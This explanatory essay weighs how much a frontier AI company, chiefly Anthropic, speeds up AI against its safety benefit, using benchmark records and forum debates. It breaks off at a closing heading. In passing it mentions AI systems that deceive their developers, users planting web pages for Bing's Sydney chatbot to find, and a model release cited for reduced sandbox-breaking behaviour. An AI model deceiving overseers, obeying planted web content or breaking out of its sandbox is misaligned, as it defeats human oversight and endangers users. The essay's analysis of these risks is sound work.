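# Why an AI company's safety benefit is harder to estimate than its acceleration of AI

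## What is being compared when an AI company's effect on risk is judged?

A frontier AI company, or AI lab, trains artificial intelligence models that are at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Some of these companies' leaders and employees think the technology they are building could end in catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the probability that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

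Anthropic is the best-known company whose founders held this fear from the start. They left OpenAI in 2021 because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Investors valued it at $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Two months earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, had resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

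Anthropic's leaders argue that the company lowers catastrophic risk by taking part in the AI race. Critics argue that another strong competitor raises the risk by making everyone move faster. Both effects could be real, in which case the company's net effect on risk depends on which is larger.

### The argument for building it, and the argument against

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two dangers. The first is that developers build AI systems that are more competent than human experts and pursue goals in conflict with human interests, and that people fail to notice, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Preventing this is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The second is that rapid progress could disrupt society and draw companies or nations into races in which they deploy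 untrustworthy systems.

Anthropic's founders gave a scientific reason for developing AI despite their fears about it. They thought that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that nobody could show convincingly that large models are dangerous without having large models to test. They added that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to have developed a model in-house to study its internal workings or alter its training.

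They also had a strategic reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should think and behave, calls building a technology that one considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also argues that a responsible company can raise its rivals' standards, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". According to *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), he told a critic in October 2026 that this works only if the company practising it is itself at the frontier.

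The case against Anthropic's approach starts with a danger its founders named themselves, that research done for safety may speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. Staying at the frontier takes money, chips and talented engineers, and rivals have to respond to what the company does with them. Outside critics therefore worry that the racing cancels much or all of the value of the safety research, as the interviewer acknowledges in the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice; Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025.) Other critics dispute the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. In an excerpt in The Week's *Anthropic*, Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* called that reasoning a warped logic that has taken hold across the industry, and said people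 remain free to refuse the future that AI companies describe.

The claim that AI is coming regardless implies that one company's participation hardly changes when it arrives, while the claim that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier implies that their presence changes the outcome. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, so a company's effect on timing and its effect on the outcome need separate names and separate estimates.

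### Acceleration, safety benefit and the world without the company

Acceleration is how much sooner dangerously capable AI arrives because of a company's activity. In an essay for the effective altruism community, Hobbhahn and Räuker define it more loosely as everything that increases the pace of AI development and so shortens the time until AI transforms the world. The looser definition doesn't separate a company's pace from the arrival date, and a company may work faster without changing that date. The Los Angeles Times reported that an outside evaluation found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. But if its rivals would have built equally dangerous systems by the same day, Anthropic's acceleration in the stricter sense is zero.

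A company's safety benefit is the reduction in catastrophic risk that results from its safety research, practices and policy work. A company may publish hundreds of good alignment papers and still have no safety benefit if no developer of a dangerous system ever uses them, or if others would have published the same results in time.

Both definitions compare the actual world with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the company had not existed or had acted differently. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and those two versions of it can give very different answers. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and he described his company's policy as driving at 90. That is restraint compared with 200 but a considerable increase compared with 60. Amodei had the first comparison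 in mind, and a critic who wishes nobody had built the faster car will naturally use the second.

The choice of alternative also depends on who is being judged. In his interview, Karnofsky considered two alternatives. In one, only Anthropic drops out. In the other, everyone who shares his view of the danger stays away from AI companies, and even then he expected only a slight slowdown, because the remaining players would take the investment and much of the talent. A third alternative would go back to before Anthropic existed. Several of its founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how AI models improve with more data and computing power, and the same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. That work counts when judging the founders, but not when judging Anthropic, and still less when judging an engineer deciding whether to take a job there now.

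A company's acceleration of AI and its safety benefit have to be measured against the same alternative, whichever one is chosen. It would be a mistake to measure acceleration against a world in which nobody founded the company, but safety benefit against a world in which the company exists and employs no safety researchers. The first comparison includes all the effects of adding a competitor, while the second leaves out most of them.

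Karnofsky's prediction is a claim about replaceability, the extent to which others would have done the same thing, and how much later. High replaceability weakens the accusation that a company accelerated AI, since rivals would have made the same advances anyway. But safety work is replaceable too. If another laboratory or a university would have found the same technique six months later, the company deserves credit only for six months of earlier use. A defender who thinks that rivals would quickly match everything the company does in building models has to explain why they would be slower to match its safety methods. One possible explanation is that rivals care less about safety.

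Estimates of these quantities differ in firmness as well as in size. A firm estimate has a narrow range set mostly by data, such as "between two and three months", worked out from a series of dated events. A soft estimate has a wide range and rests more on judgement, such as "somewhere between nothing and two years, probably under one". A soft estimate can still be correct, and a firm one can be wrong if its data measure something other than the quantity in question.

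### Net effect as a difference

The two effects fit into one short formula:

Net effect = B − A

The company's net effect on catastrophic risk is B − A, where B is the safety benefit and A is the harm from acceleration, both measured as changes in risk in percentage points. A positive result means that the company has made a catastrophe less likely. The formula leaves out AI's other effects. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls his earlier hopes for enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, and a person who shares those hopes may welcome faster progress for that reason. A full moral verdict would have to include those gains.

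The harm has two factors:

A = m × h

Here m is the number of months by which the company brings forward the arrival of dangerous AI, and h is the risk that each of those months adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if dangerous AI arrives in a given January and 9.9% if it arrives one month later, because researchers, companies and governments have a little more time to prepare. Then h is 0.1 percentage points, and a company that brings the date forward by three months adds 0.3 percentage points of risk.

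Multiplying in this way assumes that every month is equally valuable, which is reasonable when m is small but not across many years. Karnofsky would like AI progress to slow down now, but he thinks a slowdown ten or twenty years ago would have been worth less per month, because people would have done little with the extra time. If he is right, h was lower in the past than it is today, so months of acceleration in different periods can't be treated as equivalent.

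The benefit is a sum over the routes by which safety work might prevent a catastrophe:

B = Σ (r × p₁ × p₂ × …)

For each route, r is the catastrophic risk it would remove if everything went well, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each required step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Karnofsky, for example, names three routes: inexpensive safety measures that rivals adopt, competition to be seen as responsible, and evidence that informs the outside world.

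To take an example with invented numbers, a company is working on a method for detecting AI systems that deceive their developers. Deceptive systems account for 10 percentage points of catastrophic risk, so r is 10. The method has a 50% chance of working on systems powerful enough to be dangerous. If it works, there is a 30% chance that the developers who need it will use it. If they do, there is a 20% chance that they would otherwise have had nothing as good in time. This last probability reflects replaceability. The benefit is 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.3 percentage points, which equals the harm from the three months above, so the net effect is zero. Someone who agrees with every other number but puts the last probability at 40% would estimate twice the benefit and conclude that the company reduces risk by 0.3 points overall. Someone who puts it at 10% would conclude that the company does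 net harm.

Adding up routes can count the same benefit twice, because two of them may address the same risk. A technique that removes deception during training and a monitor that catches deception afterwards cannot both be credited with preventing the same catastrophe. A single piece of work can also affect both halves of the formula. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counts it as safety research but notes that the field often debates this, because the technique also made AI systems more commercially valuable. The formula does not require deciding whether the technique was safety research, since any reduction in risk goes into B and any hastening of dangerous AI goes into m.

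The symbols also help show where people disagree. Hobbhahn and Räuker distinguished four attitudes to acceleration. Some people think artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, may be so terrible that anything that brings it closer is bad. They are in effect assuming an h too large for any plausible benefit to outweigh. Others accept some acceleration as a side effect of safety work on the best models, hoping the whole field will adopt safer ones. A third group wants safety-minded developers to control the strongest systems and decide who gets access, which adds a route to B. Finally, a few people may be confident that alignment is solved or soon will be, and for them h is zero or even negative. Hobbhahn and Räuker did not find any one attitude clearly superior. They observed that refusing to accelerate would be the natural default if everyone in AI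 worked on alignment, and that the case for the second and third attitudes comes from the presence of developers who do not.

### Months on one side, probabilities on the other

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| m | time by which the company brings dangerous AI forward | months |
| h | risk added by each of those months | percentage points per month |
| A = m × h | harm from acceleration | percentage points |
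| r | risk that a route would remove if every step succeeded | percentage points |
| p₁, p₂, … | chance that each step succeeds | none |
| B | safety benefit, summed over routes | percentage points |

Everyday arguments about AI companies tend to overlook the different units in the right-hand column. Suppose a critic says that a company has brought dangerous AI three months closer, and a defender replies that it has cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. These claims don't yet contradict each other, and one can't be subtracted from the other, because the first is a length of time and the second is a change in probability. To compare them, the critic first has to supply h, the increase in risk per month of acceleration. If h is 0.01 percentage points per month, three months add 0.03 points of risk, and the company has reduced risk overall. If h is 0.1, they add 0.3 points, and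 the company has increased risk overall.

Evidence about m can be collected. Companies release models on known dates, testers score those models on common benchmarks, and anyone can measure how long a rival takes to match a new result. B is harder to measure because, although safety work leaves plenty of documents, its benefit is a catastrophe that did not happen. According to Constantin, Amodei said in his October reply that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A company can count the requests it blocks, but it can't know which of them, if any, would have ended in an attack.

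This contrast leads to a two-part claim to be tested. The first part is that acceleration is easier to estimate than safety benefit. This is plausible for m, the months of acceleration, but A also depends on h, the value of a month's delay, and no company publishes a date or score that would reveal h. Multiplying a firm figure for m by a guess at h may leave A nearly as uncertain as the safety benefit, B. The second part is that the contrast biases net verdicts. People may count the harm they can date and treat the benefit they cannot measure as zero, which would count against the company. The bias could also favor the company, because a lack of records leaves room for optimism and some of the people best placed to estimate the benefit have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, says himself that he is not exactly a neutral party.

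## What can be observed about how much one company speeds up AI?

To estimate m, the number of months by which a company brings dangerous AI forward, we can observe release dates, benchmark scores, how long rivals take to catch up, and some information about the chips and money used to build the models. These records cover only existing models, so they can show that a company made an ability available earlier, but that is only a first step towards showing that it brought dangerous AI closer.

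### Release dates and index scores

Release dates are the simplest of these records. Companies announce their models publicly, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compiles the dates. But one model can have several dates. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Its dates also vary slightly between pages. Its table of record-setting models gives 31 March 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its count of how long each model held the lead implies 25 March. A six-day difference matters here because the effects being estimated are often only a few weeks long. Outsiders also seldom know when a company finished training a model, or how long it then held the model back for testing.

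Dates mean little without some measure of how good each model was. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, stop distinguishing the best models once they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch says it fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating a model's general ability to its expected result, so that easy and hard tests can contribute to the same scale. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from model developers and benchmark creators, so developers have some control over the index's inputs.

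The index also shows how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, thanks to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate was 6 points a year among earlier models. These rates can be used to convert a lead in points into a lead in time. At the recent rate, a model 7 points ahead of its rivals is half a year ahead.

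### Deleting Anthropic from the record table

One way to estimate a company's direct effect on the frontier is to list the models that had the highest score when they came out, remove that company's models, and measure how far the top score falls.

Epoch AI's list, which uses data from 1 September 2026, has one series for reasoning models and one for the rest. The two have to be merged to show which models led the whole field. For example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record in its own series, but OpenAI's o1-mini had scored higher almost six weeks earlier. The merged list starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and contains 17 later record-setters, three of them from Anthropic.

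| Anthropic's record | Best rival at the time | Lead in points | Lead in weeks, at the rate of the time | Days until a rival passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 | 0.32 | 3 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | GPT-4o | 1.20 | 10 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 | 3 | 86 |

OpenAI ended all three leads, first with GPT-4 Turbo, then with o1-mini, and then with GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after the date of Epoch's data.

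The fourth column is the lead divided by the yearly rate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lead of 1.20 points at 6 points a year is a fifth of a year, or a little over ten weeks. This is the least certain number in the table, because progress was speeding up in 2024 and the date of the speedup is open to dispute. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. At the faster rate, the same lead is between four and five weeks.

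The times in the last column, given in days, are longer than those in weeks beside them because released models improve in jumps. OpenAI's o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, so OpenAI probably had a model scoring above 130 in-house for some time before releasing one. The last column is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much sooner Anthropic gave the public a model of that quality.

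Adding the three leads together would be a mistake, because once a rival passes Anthropic, the real frontier and the frontier without Anthropic are the same again, and nothing carries over to the next lead. Anthropic led on 210 of the 1,269 days between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, about one in six. Averaged over the whole period, using the weeks in the table, the frontier without Anthropic would have been about one week behind the real one.

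The same test gives a much larger number for OpenAI. Its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 on 23 April 2026, when the best model from anyone else was Claude Opus 4.7 at 155.93. Without OpenAI, the top score that day would have been 5.8 points lower, a difference of about five months of progress. The test can therefore detect a large effect, although the one it measured for Anthropic was small.

However, when two companies are close together, deleting one at a time can hide their combined effect. On 9 June 2026, deleting OpenAI would not have set the frontier back at all, because Fable 5 was in the lead, and deleting Anthropic would have set it back three weeks. Deleting both would have left Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on top with 154.61, almost 8 points lower, a setback of nearly seven months. Either company could have correctly said that AI would have been about as advanced without it, but only because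 the other was there. The three-week figure is suited to judging Anthropic's presence alone, and the seven-month figure to judging the competition between the two companies.

### How firm a one-point lead is

Anthropic's leads are all smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Each interval is roughly eight times as wide as the gap between the two models' scores. Epoch AI says it ranks models by their central estimates and counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader.

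Epoch also re-estimates old scores when it adds models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index. Small revisions can change who led and when. In June 2026 Epoch announced that Anthropic's Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, as the news site ProPakistani reported. Another edition of Epoch AI's data gives Fable 5 161.00 points and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29, so Fable 5 never led. That edition contains an Anthropic record in 2026, set by Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, but OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex the same day. In the September data, Opus 4.6 misses the record by 0.09 points. Anthropic's time at the top in 2026 is therefore either 86 days or less than one day, depending on the edition.

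These errors don't cancel out, because deleting a company's models can lower the top score or leave it unchanged but never raise it. If several companies were exactly equal in ability, random errors in the scores would sometimes put each of them on top, and the test would measure some acceleration from each. Part of Anthropic's one-week average may well be this kind of noise.

Other ways of combining benchmarks produce different leaders. Opus 4.6 took first place on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, though Artificial Analysis had not yet finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic also has a version of the Epoch index that uses its own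 benchmarks. Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that on this version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two. Outsiders who converted the result to Epoch's scale found the model roughly on trend. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's version has more coding tasks and more tasks that a model works through independently in many steps, while Epoch's gives more weight to progress in advanced mathematics.

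If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, coding ability is the more relevant measure of acceleration, and Anthropic's contribution looks larger by that measure.

### What deleting a company's models leaves out

The removal test does not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public and which had no official Epoch score when Todd was writing. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, which he had heard was slightly too high. The best public model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.55. Even if the estimate was a full point too high, Mythos Preview had a bigger lead than any in the table, although that lead lasted only about two weeks, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out. According to a summary by Globaia, the inclusion of newer unreleased models was the main reason that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured faster progress at Anthropic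 than the company had published.

The test can also underestimate Anthropic's effect because it assumes that OpenAI and Google would have released the same models on the same days if Anthropic had never existed. That is unlikely, since a company that fears losing customers may train a larger model, shorten its testing or bring a launch forward. If Anthropic had spent the whole period one week behind the leader, the removal test would give it an acceleration of zero, even though the leader might have hurried because of Anthropic. A company's success also attracts investors to the whole field, and some of their money goes to other AI companies.

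The estimate can also be too high, because it assumes that without Anthropic, its staff would disappear along with its models. If the founders who led the training of GPT-3 had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI might itself have made the advances behind Claude, and it would have had the staff of both companies to work on them. Many of Anthropic's chips and customers would also have gone to a competitor.

Counting the work Anthropic's staff would have done elsewhere can at most cancel the direct effect of its releases, or turn it slightly negative if one merged team would have been faster than two. The effect of competition on rivals has no such limit. If Anthropic's presence made each of its rivals 5% faster for three years, the frontier would be almost two months further ahead, compared with the removal test's average of one week. The 5% is invented, and the real figure can't be estimated from the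 records above, but the removal test is more likely to greatly underestimate Anthropic's acceleration of AI than to greatly overestimate it.

### How long rivals take to catch up

A short lead suggests that others were close to the same result. Epoch AI found that the typical record-holder since GPT-4 has kept first place for about seven weeks, while GPT-4 kept it for 352 days. Anthropic's three leads lasted between six and twelve weeks. Few companies could plan, train and release a new model in that time, so the models that overtook Claude were probably well under way before the Claude models they beat came out.

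A second measure of catching up is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated for Epoch that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap in ability at 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the long-run trend of 14 points a year. The frontier was moving faster than that trend in early 2026, which explains some of the mismatch, and an average gap in points need not correspond exactly to an average gap in time.

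The lag behind particular Claude models is similar. Epoch's September scores put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 149.97. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed it within 21 weeks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Claude Opus 4.6 within 23 weeks. So by this measure, a company that gives its models away matched each of these Claude models in about five months.

If the followers had worked independently, Anthropic couldn't have sped anything up by more than five months. But one way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it described its defences against illicit distillation of Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a follower learned from Claude,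 it would probably have made less progress without Claude. A short lag can therefore mean either that the leader was easily replaceable or that it was speeding up everyone else. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the followers trained on, and companies seldom publish that in any detail, especially when they have copied a competitor.

### Chips, revenue and investment

The removal test depends on whether Anthropic's resources would have gone to its rivals, so records of those resources should help. The first resource is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI publishes estimates of it and labels its confidence in them. It estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and labels this "likely". Its estimate for GPT-5 is twice as large but labeled "speculative". It has no estimate for Claude Opus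 4, the later Opus models or Fable 5. Its most confident estimates are for open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and open models rarely set records.

Outsiders have to infer the rest from prices. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. He argues that an unusually big training run produces new abilities sooner, but that the company can't keep increasing its computing power at that rate. If he is right, the jump made one release come earlier and did little to change the longer-term pace. He thought this explanation, or a fluke, was more plausible than a lasting acceleration.

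The supply of chips also affects how replaceable a company is. Chips had been getting about 30% cheaper to rent each year, but in the four months before Todd wrote, the price rose by 30%. When chips are that scarce, any that Anthropic rents are unavailable to OpenAI or Google, so without Anthropic, nearly as many chips would have been training AI. Over several years, however, Anthropic's demand could increase the total supply, because high prices encourage manufacturers and data-centre builders to expand.

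Todd prefers revenue as a measure because it is the hardest to fake, since customers don't pay for a high benchmark score unless the model is useful to them. He estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- or fourfold each year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. These figures exclude Gemini because Google doesn't report its revenue separately. The 2026 rates are also extrapolated from a few months. Anthropic's first-quarter growth would have multiplied its revenue by 81 over a full year, and Todd doubted that it could continue.

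Total customer spending grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, so some of Anthropic's revenue was probably new to the industry rather than taken from OpenAI. New revenue helps pay for chips and researchers. But better models from any company might have attracted that money. Businesses that pay for Claude to write software might have paid OpenAI for the same thing a few months later.

Investment is even harder to interpret. The approximate sums are public, and they follow technical success. For example, the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presented the November models as a boost for the company's stock-market debut. But nobody knows how much of Anthropic's funding would otherwise have gone to its competitors, as Karnofsky expects, and how much would have gone outside AI. Todd proposed a way to use revenue to tell whether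 Anthropic is speeding up the industry. Once Anthropic accounts for most of the industry's sales, it can no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI. If its revenue still increases tenfold a year after that, it will have sped up the whole industry's growth. If its growth slows to OpenAI's rate, much of its earlier growth came from taking market share.

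## Does an earlier release mean that dangerous AI arrives earlier?

Release dates, benchmark scores and revenue describe products that people can already use, whereas m concerns the arrival of dangerous AI, so estimating m requires explaining what an earlier product changed afterwards. Two attempts to quantify this on online forums in 2023 gave answers ranging from a few days to five months.

### Three to five months

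In June 2023, two years before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, a list of ways to lower the risk from misaligned AI that included building a successful and careful AI lab. He thought helping AI labs had the highest downside of anything on the list but was often worth doing. He also thought the argument that staying out would barely slow AI down deserved to be judged on its merits.

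One commenter, who favored public campaigns to slow the companies down, disagreed. The commenter wrote that a careful lab at the frontier puts competitive pressure on the leading company, which then moves faster and releases things with less care. Karnofsky accepted that this happens but expected the effect to be small, because plenty of other companies would put pressure on the leader anyway, and he asked for numbers.

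The commenter guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had caused OpenAI to add two significant product features and had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. They attributed most of that speedup to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they believed OpenAI had released earlier because of Anthropic. They also argued that the field was not crowded, since Google had not been a serious player for seven months. Without Anthropic, they thought, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a plainer GPT-4.

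Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier would make transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform the world) arrive earlier by the same number of months. He thought that changing one product's launch date would not have much affected other technologies. The commenter answered that the change in the product's date was, if anything, a lower bound on the change in transformative AI's arrival, because an earlier ChatGPT brought investment, demand for chips and talented people into the field sooner, and AI would then speed up the development of more AI.

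Karnofsky rejected the lower bound for several reasons. Research and scaling would have continued while OpenAI held ChatGPT back, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to go at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned just as much. Politicians would have started paying attention later, which is a drawback of delay for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. He also couldn't see how bringing several events forward by three months could bring the whole process forward by more than three, since those events were nearly certain to happen eventually.

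They were also partly answering different questions. Karnofsky assumed that GPT-4 would have come out on the same day with or without ChatGPT, while the commenter thought that Anthropic had hastened both. If only ChatGPT came out earlier, the effect lasted just the few months until GPT-4 would have shown everyone how good AI had become. If both came out earlier, there was no later release on a fixed date to end the effect.

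Karnofsky described two ways investors might react. ChatGPT may have caused so much excitement that money and people arrived as fast as anyone could organize them, in which case releasing it three months earlier would have brought the money three months earlier. Or investors may respond to how good the best visible AI is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. He guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between.

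Compounding does not prove the commenter right. Suppose that the speed of AI progress depends only on how good AI already is, because better models attract more money and help to build the next ones. A push that moves the field three months ahead will then bring every later milestone forward by exactly three months. The gap in ability between a world with the push and one without it keeps growing, just as the gap in dollars grows between two savings accounts opened three months apart, but the gap in time stays the same.

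The gain exceeds three months only if the release added something that would otherwise never have come, such as another competitor who stays in the race. The commenter did have this in mind, mentioning that one more strong company shows other investors that competition is possible. The gain falls below three months only if some of the progress proceeds on a schedule the release doesn't affect, for example because chip factories take years to build. If outside causes like these are speeding progress up, the same head start in ability also amounts to less time, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead in 2024.

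In mid-2022, Karnofsky worried about this kind of acceleration and was much more negative about a careful lab than he was in 2023. By then ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more company could speed AI up only a little more, though he still called himself ambivalent.

### Ten billion dollars

The commenter offered three to five months as a rough guess, without showing how a product's release date affects when powerful AI arrives. Five months before that comment, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka had worked through the arithmetic in much more detail. Christiano had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more useful and profitable. He thought that RLHF had added little to profits so far, since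 simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it by the time it mattered.

Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with most of that. He also disputed that others would have done the same work, arguing that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF training. He didn't count Anthropic because it had many of the same people.

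Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it gave the public an easy way to talk to the model. In his view, people had not noticed how good AI had become, and would have found out by GPT-4's release at the latest. He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit, because ChatGPT was one of many causes of investment in AI. Others included OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the design behind modern language models). If each received credit on Habryka's scale, Christiano argued, the total would far exceed the whole variation in AI investment.

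This adding-up check is useful because it forces people to state a total. Christiano asked how much investment there was and how much it could have varied, and Habryka gave these figures:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion.
- It might vary by about 50% from year to year.
- About half of that variation depended on which products took off, which gives $50 billion to $125 billion.
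- ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore between 8% and 20% of the part that products could explain.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total, a figure he had earlier found absurd. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought it would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

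Christiano did not show how he converted a percentage into weeks, but a comment by Carl Shulman, which Karnofsky quoted in the *Playbook*, allows a rough check. Shulman pointed out that the effective computing power behind AI grows at least fourfold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of another's resources is only a year or two behind. At exactly fourfold growth, 2% more resources would save about five days and 5% more about thirteen, close to Christiano's one to two weeks. To gain three to five months through resources alone, a company would have to raise the whole field's resources by 40–80% and keep them there.

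Habryka himself estimated that ChatGPT had shortened timelines by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted would shorten them three to five times as much as other money in AI, because that money would go more directly into building general AI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. When Reuters reported that ChatGPT had set a record for user growth, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

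The total was uncertain. Another participant put the big technology companies' combined investment nearer $50 billion, against Habryka's $100 billion to $400 billion. This participant calculated that if four of the companies had each invested $50 billion, each would have been paying for about 55,000 extra staff, when each company's entire workforce was between 100,000 and 200,000. The lower estimate alone would raise ChatGPT's share to about 7%.

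### When the parts do not add up to the whole

Christiano later corrected his own check, in Habryka's favor. The variances from independent causes add up to 100% of the total, but their effects do not. Suppose that investment typically varies by $100 billion in either direction. If the effects added up directly, ten causes of $10 billion each would account for all of that variation. But independent causes partly cancel out, since some push investment up while others push it down, so it takes a hundred such causes (the square of 100 is a hundred times the square of 10). There could therefore be ten times as many causes of ChatGPT's size as the simple check would allow.

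Another participant objected that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total even without randomness. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each one's counterfactual effect equals the company's whole impact, so their effects add up to twice that impact. Similarly, Google's leaders might have spent more only because they saw ChatGPT succeed and were the sort of people who would respond to it.

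The removal test for Anthropic and OpenAI produced the opposite error, since their separate effects added up to far less than their combined effect. Judging contributors one at a time understates the effect of companies that could replace each other and overstates the effect of people who depend on each other. The adding-up check can expose a wild overestimate, but an estimate can pass it and still be wrong, or fail it by a modest margin and still be right.

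Habryka and Christiano also had something close to a natural experiment on replaceability. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began behaving badly in public. Habryka relied on guesses by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. If so, that method had produced a product Habryka called economically unviable, and RLHF had mattered a great deal. Other participants thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. Because several things had changed at once, the case couldn't settle how replaceable RLHF was.

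Christiano later added a much smaller estimate to his post in a footnote. He wildly guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought his work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and cut the time to powerful AI by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

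He also argued that slowing AI down now leads to some catching up later, because people who underestimate AI for longer spend less on it at first, then increase spending faster when they realize their mistake. If he is right, part of any delay disappears before dangerous AI arrives. Part of any acceleration disappears too, because a company that brings spending forward makes the later increase smaller.

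### The estimates side by side

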